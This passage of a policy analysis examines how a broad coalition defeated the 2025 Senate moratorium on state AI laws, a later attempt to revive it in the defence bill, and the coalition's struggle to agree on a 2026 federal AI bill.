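Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had been the moratorium's most outspoken Republican critic. On June 29, she agreed to a compromise with Cruz that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, including those protecting children online and Tennessee's law against copying a musician's voice with AI. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, she also hoped the deal would help advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

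That night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. A state law could still lose its protection if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. On Monday, several advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders.

*The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Nguyen's July 2025 report for The Verge, describes a second campaign that day. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer with contacts in the White House, persuaded the broadcaster Steve Bannon to devote the first hour of his programme to the moratorium. Bannon then promised Blackburn his audience's support if she left the deal. Davis says 3,000 people contacted their senators a total of 9,000 times. He also phoned Trump's staff and asked them to keep the president quiet.

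Bannon announced around 6 p.m. that Blackburn would oppose the moratorium, and she confirmed it at 8 p.m. An hour later she filed an amendment to remove the moratorium, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as a cosponsor. The Senate adopted the amendment after 4 a.m. by 99 votes to one. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider bill, cast the only vote against the amendment.

### Breadth, one senator or a late rush?

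Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, who took part in the opposition, told CalMatters that pressure from a wide range of groups was the key to defeating the moratorium. Republican governors and attorneys general gave Republican senators a reason to oppose it that had nothing to do with Democrats or AI safety, namely the right of states to make their own laws. Senators from Arkansas or Tennessee would have found it much harder to ignore their own governors than a letter from a Washington nonprofit.

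The timing suggests that the coalition's breadth doesn't fully explain the outcome. Republican governors (2025), including Tennessee's, wrote to congressional leaders on June 27, and Blackburn made her deal with Cruz two days later. On Monday morning, the moratorium's supporters still seemed to have enough votes. The letters may have helped shorten the moratorium from ten years to five, but they had not defeated it by then.

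A second explanation attributes the outcome mainly to Blackburn. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if she hadn't withdrawn (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The Senate had 47 Democrats, and Nguyen counts Josh Hawley and Rand Paul as firm Republican opponents. Blackburn brought the total to 50, one short of what an amendment needs, and Susan Collins of Maine then provided the last vote.

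Blackburn's vote may not have been decisive, though. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* lists Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as another rebel. If Johnson had stayed opposed and Collins had still joined, the amendment would have had 51 votes without Blackburn. But Collins signed on only after Blackburn changed sides, so nobody can tell whether Collins would have joined without her.

Blackburn's choice also affected what her colleagues believed about the deal. She was known for her work on children's safety and had negotiated the exemptions herself, so her support suggested to other Republicans that the deal protected children, and her withdrawal gave them reason to doubt it. Her role was close to that of the informational pivot in Caillaud and Tirole's model, except that Blackburn, the person best placed to persuade others on the sponsor's behalf, changed her mind.

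It's less clear who changed it. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Nguyen that events went largely as Bannon and Davis described. Blackburn's spokesperson denied that Bannon had persuaded her to leave the deal, and she herself cited problems with its language. That supports the LawAI account, but a senator would rather cite a drafting problem than a broadcaster's pressure. Both campaigns reached her office on the same day, so there is no good way to separate their effects.

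The calls to other senators could also have mattered. Spread evenly over all 100 offices, 9,000 contacts would be 90 each. If a senator's office gets about 3,000 messages a week, the rough figure used earlier for members of Congress, that would be about a fifth of a normal day's messages. If callers contacted only the 53 Republicans, each office would have received about 170, or two-fifths of a day's messages. That is enough for staff to notice, especially when the callers are the party's most committed voters. However, the count comes from Davis, who had a strong incentive to make it sound impressive.

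This argument holds even if fewer than 99 senators opposed the moratorium. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, the policy analyst Neil Chilson says that Republican leaders arranged the vote after Blackburn's withdrawal confused their side. He says they wanted a unanimous result to reunite the party before the vote on the whole bill, but Tillis voted against removing the moratorium. Chilson calls the real outcome a very close win for the moratorium's opponents. Cruz's vote to remove his own proposal supports this account.

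The late rush explains only the size of the defeat, since leaders had no reason to give up until they expected to lose. The most convincing explanation of the defeat itself is broad opposition combined with a few pivotal senators. The opposition kept several Republicans doubtful for weeks and included people who could talk to each of them. Lobbying on the last day then focused mostly on one senator and the president's staff. A future campaign should plan for a margin of one or two votes, because the 48 or so extra votes in July probably came from senators who joined the winning side to hide a defeat.

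It is also unclear how much safety groups contributed to the victory. Transformer credits Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and LawAI with coalition-building that may have changed Blackburn's mind, but notes that she had been willing to accept the moratorium when she believed child safety and musicians' rights were exempt. It also says that a moratorium limited to state laws on extreme risks, such as SB 1047, would probably have passed. If so, the safety groups won because the moratorium threatened their partners' interests, and they could lose a narrower fight that doesn't affect those partners.

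### The second attempt, in the defence bill

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republican leaders were looking at putting a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the annual defence bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Trump publicly asked Congress to pass such a ban in that bill or a separate one. He had said nothing in public on the night of the July vote.

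Much of the earlier coalition came back within days. On November 25, a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general sent a letter opposing the federal ban, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). Government Technology's *Lawmaker Pushes Back on Federal AI Rule Moratorium* reports that Guffey and Larson again led a letter from state legislators, which more than 270 signed and Americans for Responsible Innovation published. House members sent their own letter, which Matsui (2025) published. Justin's *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules* reports that the governors of Arkansas, Utah and Florida also objected.

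On December 2 Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The organisers had evidently kept their contacts since the summer. The second campaign took far less time to assemble because it could reuse the same lead legislators, much of the same argument and an existing group of attorneys general.

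This defeat is better evidence that breadth helps than the July vote, because the president was openly on the other side and the result didn't depend on one senator's change of mind. But it was also easier to achieve, because the defence bill needed 60 Senate votes and Democrats could have blocked it without Republican help. Democratic Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii had already called the provision a "poison pill". Republican leaders may have dropped it mainly to avoid endangering a bill they had to pass.

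### Can so broad an alliance agree on a law?

Congress twice considered banning state AI rules with almost no federal rules to replace them. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* describes a coalition of child-safety groups, Steve Bannon's wing of the Republican Party, AI safety advocates and the left, united by opposition to the ban. The coalition faced a harder choice in June 2026, because the draft Great American AI Act paired a freeze on state AI laws with federal audits.

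The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks the coalition failed this test. In *The Flood*, an essay published about a month after the draft, he calls it "almost impossibly broad". He considers it very good at delaying bad bills but hard to move towards a bargain, because most unions, child-safety groups and populists would never give up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on advanced AI. Safety groups that depend on these partners therefore can't accept such a bargain either, even if it would reduce the risks they care about most.

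Leicht's main evidence is that Americans for Responsible Innovation responded to the draft with advertisements against Trahan, its Democratic co-author. The advertisements attacked preemption and left out the draft's safety provisions. Leicht doubts the bill would have passed even without the advertisements, but he worries that other politicians considering an unusual compromise will expect the same treatment and avoid the subject. He admits he liked the draft, and nobody can count the politicians who stay away for this reason.

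An example with three partners shows why agreement is harder than opposition. The table lists what each partner would gain or lose from four possible parts of a federal law.

| Provision | Safety groups | Child-safety groups | Unions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of advanced models | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Freeze on some state laws | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Federal rules for children's chatbots | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Notice of layoffs caused by AI | 0 | 0 | +3 |

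All three partners oppose the freeze on its own. If Congress adds audits, the safety groups gain 3 but the other two partners still lose 2 each, and the alliance splits. With all four provisions, all three partners gain. But if the first two provisions had a 15% chance of becoming law together, and each of the other two cut that chance by a third, the full package would have less than a 7% chance. Asking for more provisions can hold the alliance together, but Congress may then reject the package.

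*AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* argues that a group opposing a bad bill can raise any objection that might persuade somebody, including ones it doesn't much care about, whereas a group trying to pass a good bill has to explain what the bill is for. Fears of catastrophe hardly came up in the 2025 debate, so defeating the moratorium did little to persuade Congress that those fears were justified. One reader of the post drew the opposite lesson, that a successful bill also needs a giant coalition and something in it for everyone.

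Lorenz's findings partly support that reader, because bills with varied backing were more likely to get through committee. However, Lorenz could observe only coalitions that had already agreed to support a bill, so his data can't show how many broad alliances tried to agree on one and failed, which is the problem Leicht describes. Even a broad coalition that agrees can fail, as the one behind the telephone tax repeal did.

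The alliance's defenders can reply that it was right to refuse the first offer. Americans for Responsible Innovation had not ruled out every bargain. In 2025 it said there was room to debate overriding a targeted set of state laws if Congress also passed a federal framework. The state legislators who wrote to Congress in June 2026 still found that year's draft far too broad. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*, they thought a freeze on laws about AI "development" could reach laws on copyright, child abuse material, discrimination and privacy. If they were right, partners with no interest in catastrophic risk still had a great deal to lose.

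Events since then have partly supported the refusal. Trahan's November outline is much closer to what the coalition wanted. The advertisements didn't drive her away from the issue, and both they and the election may have pushed her towards the change. The September letter asking the Senate for a federal floor suggests that the alliance can agree on a principle, but its members have not shown that they can agree on the duties a law should impose, or on what to give up to get the necessary Republican votes.

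Safety groups disagreed about the June draft. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI Action defended the draft's system of outside auditors in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In a commentary published by LawAI, a researcher who calls himself an "AI safety guy" called several of the draft's proposals consequential, but acknowledged that Trahan had accepted broad preemption in return. This disagreement weakens Leicht's picture of a movement committed to a single strategy, although the best-funded groups rejected the draft.

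Leicht wants donors to support many separate safety organisations, with different politics and partners, so that some can negotiate while others refuse. A Republican who distrusts unions could then work with a national-security group, and opponents would find it harder to campaign against "AI safety" as a single faction. He also sets out the opposite case, that safety advocates should stay with their current coalition because Democrats will lead any technology regulation and can't win a majority against labour and child-safety groups.

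Separate organisations would make compromise easier, but they would also increase the free-riding and duplication that coalitions are meant to reduce. If eight groups bring a senator eight different bills, she may reasonably wait until they agree. The groups could limit this problem by sharing two or three requests, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and dividing the legislators among themselves. Each group could still take its own position on preemption.

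A safety group in the present alliance could also sign letters against particular texts without promising its partners that it will oppose all preemption. That would leave it free to support a better text later. Before the new Congress takes up a bill, the group should ask each partner what it would want in return for accepting a limit on state laws. Bannon told Nguyen that he was against "completely unregulated AI", not AI itself. If he and the Republican governors would support mandatory testing, they could help win the four Republican votes a bill needs in the Senate.
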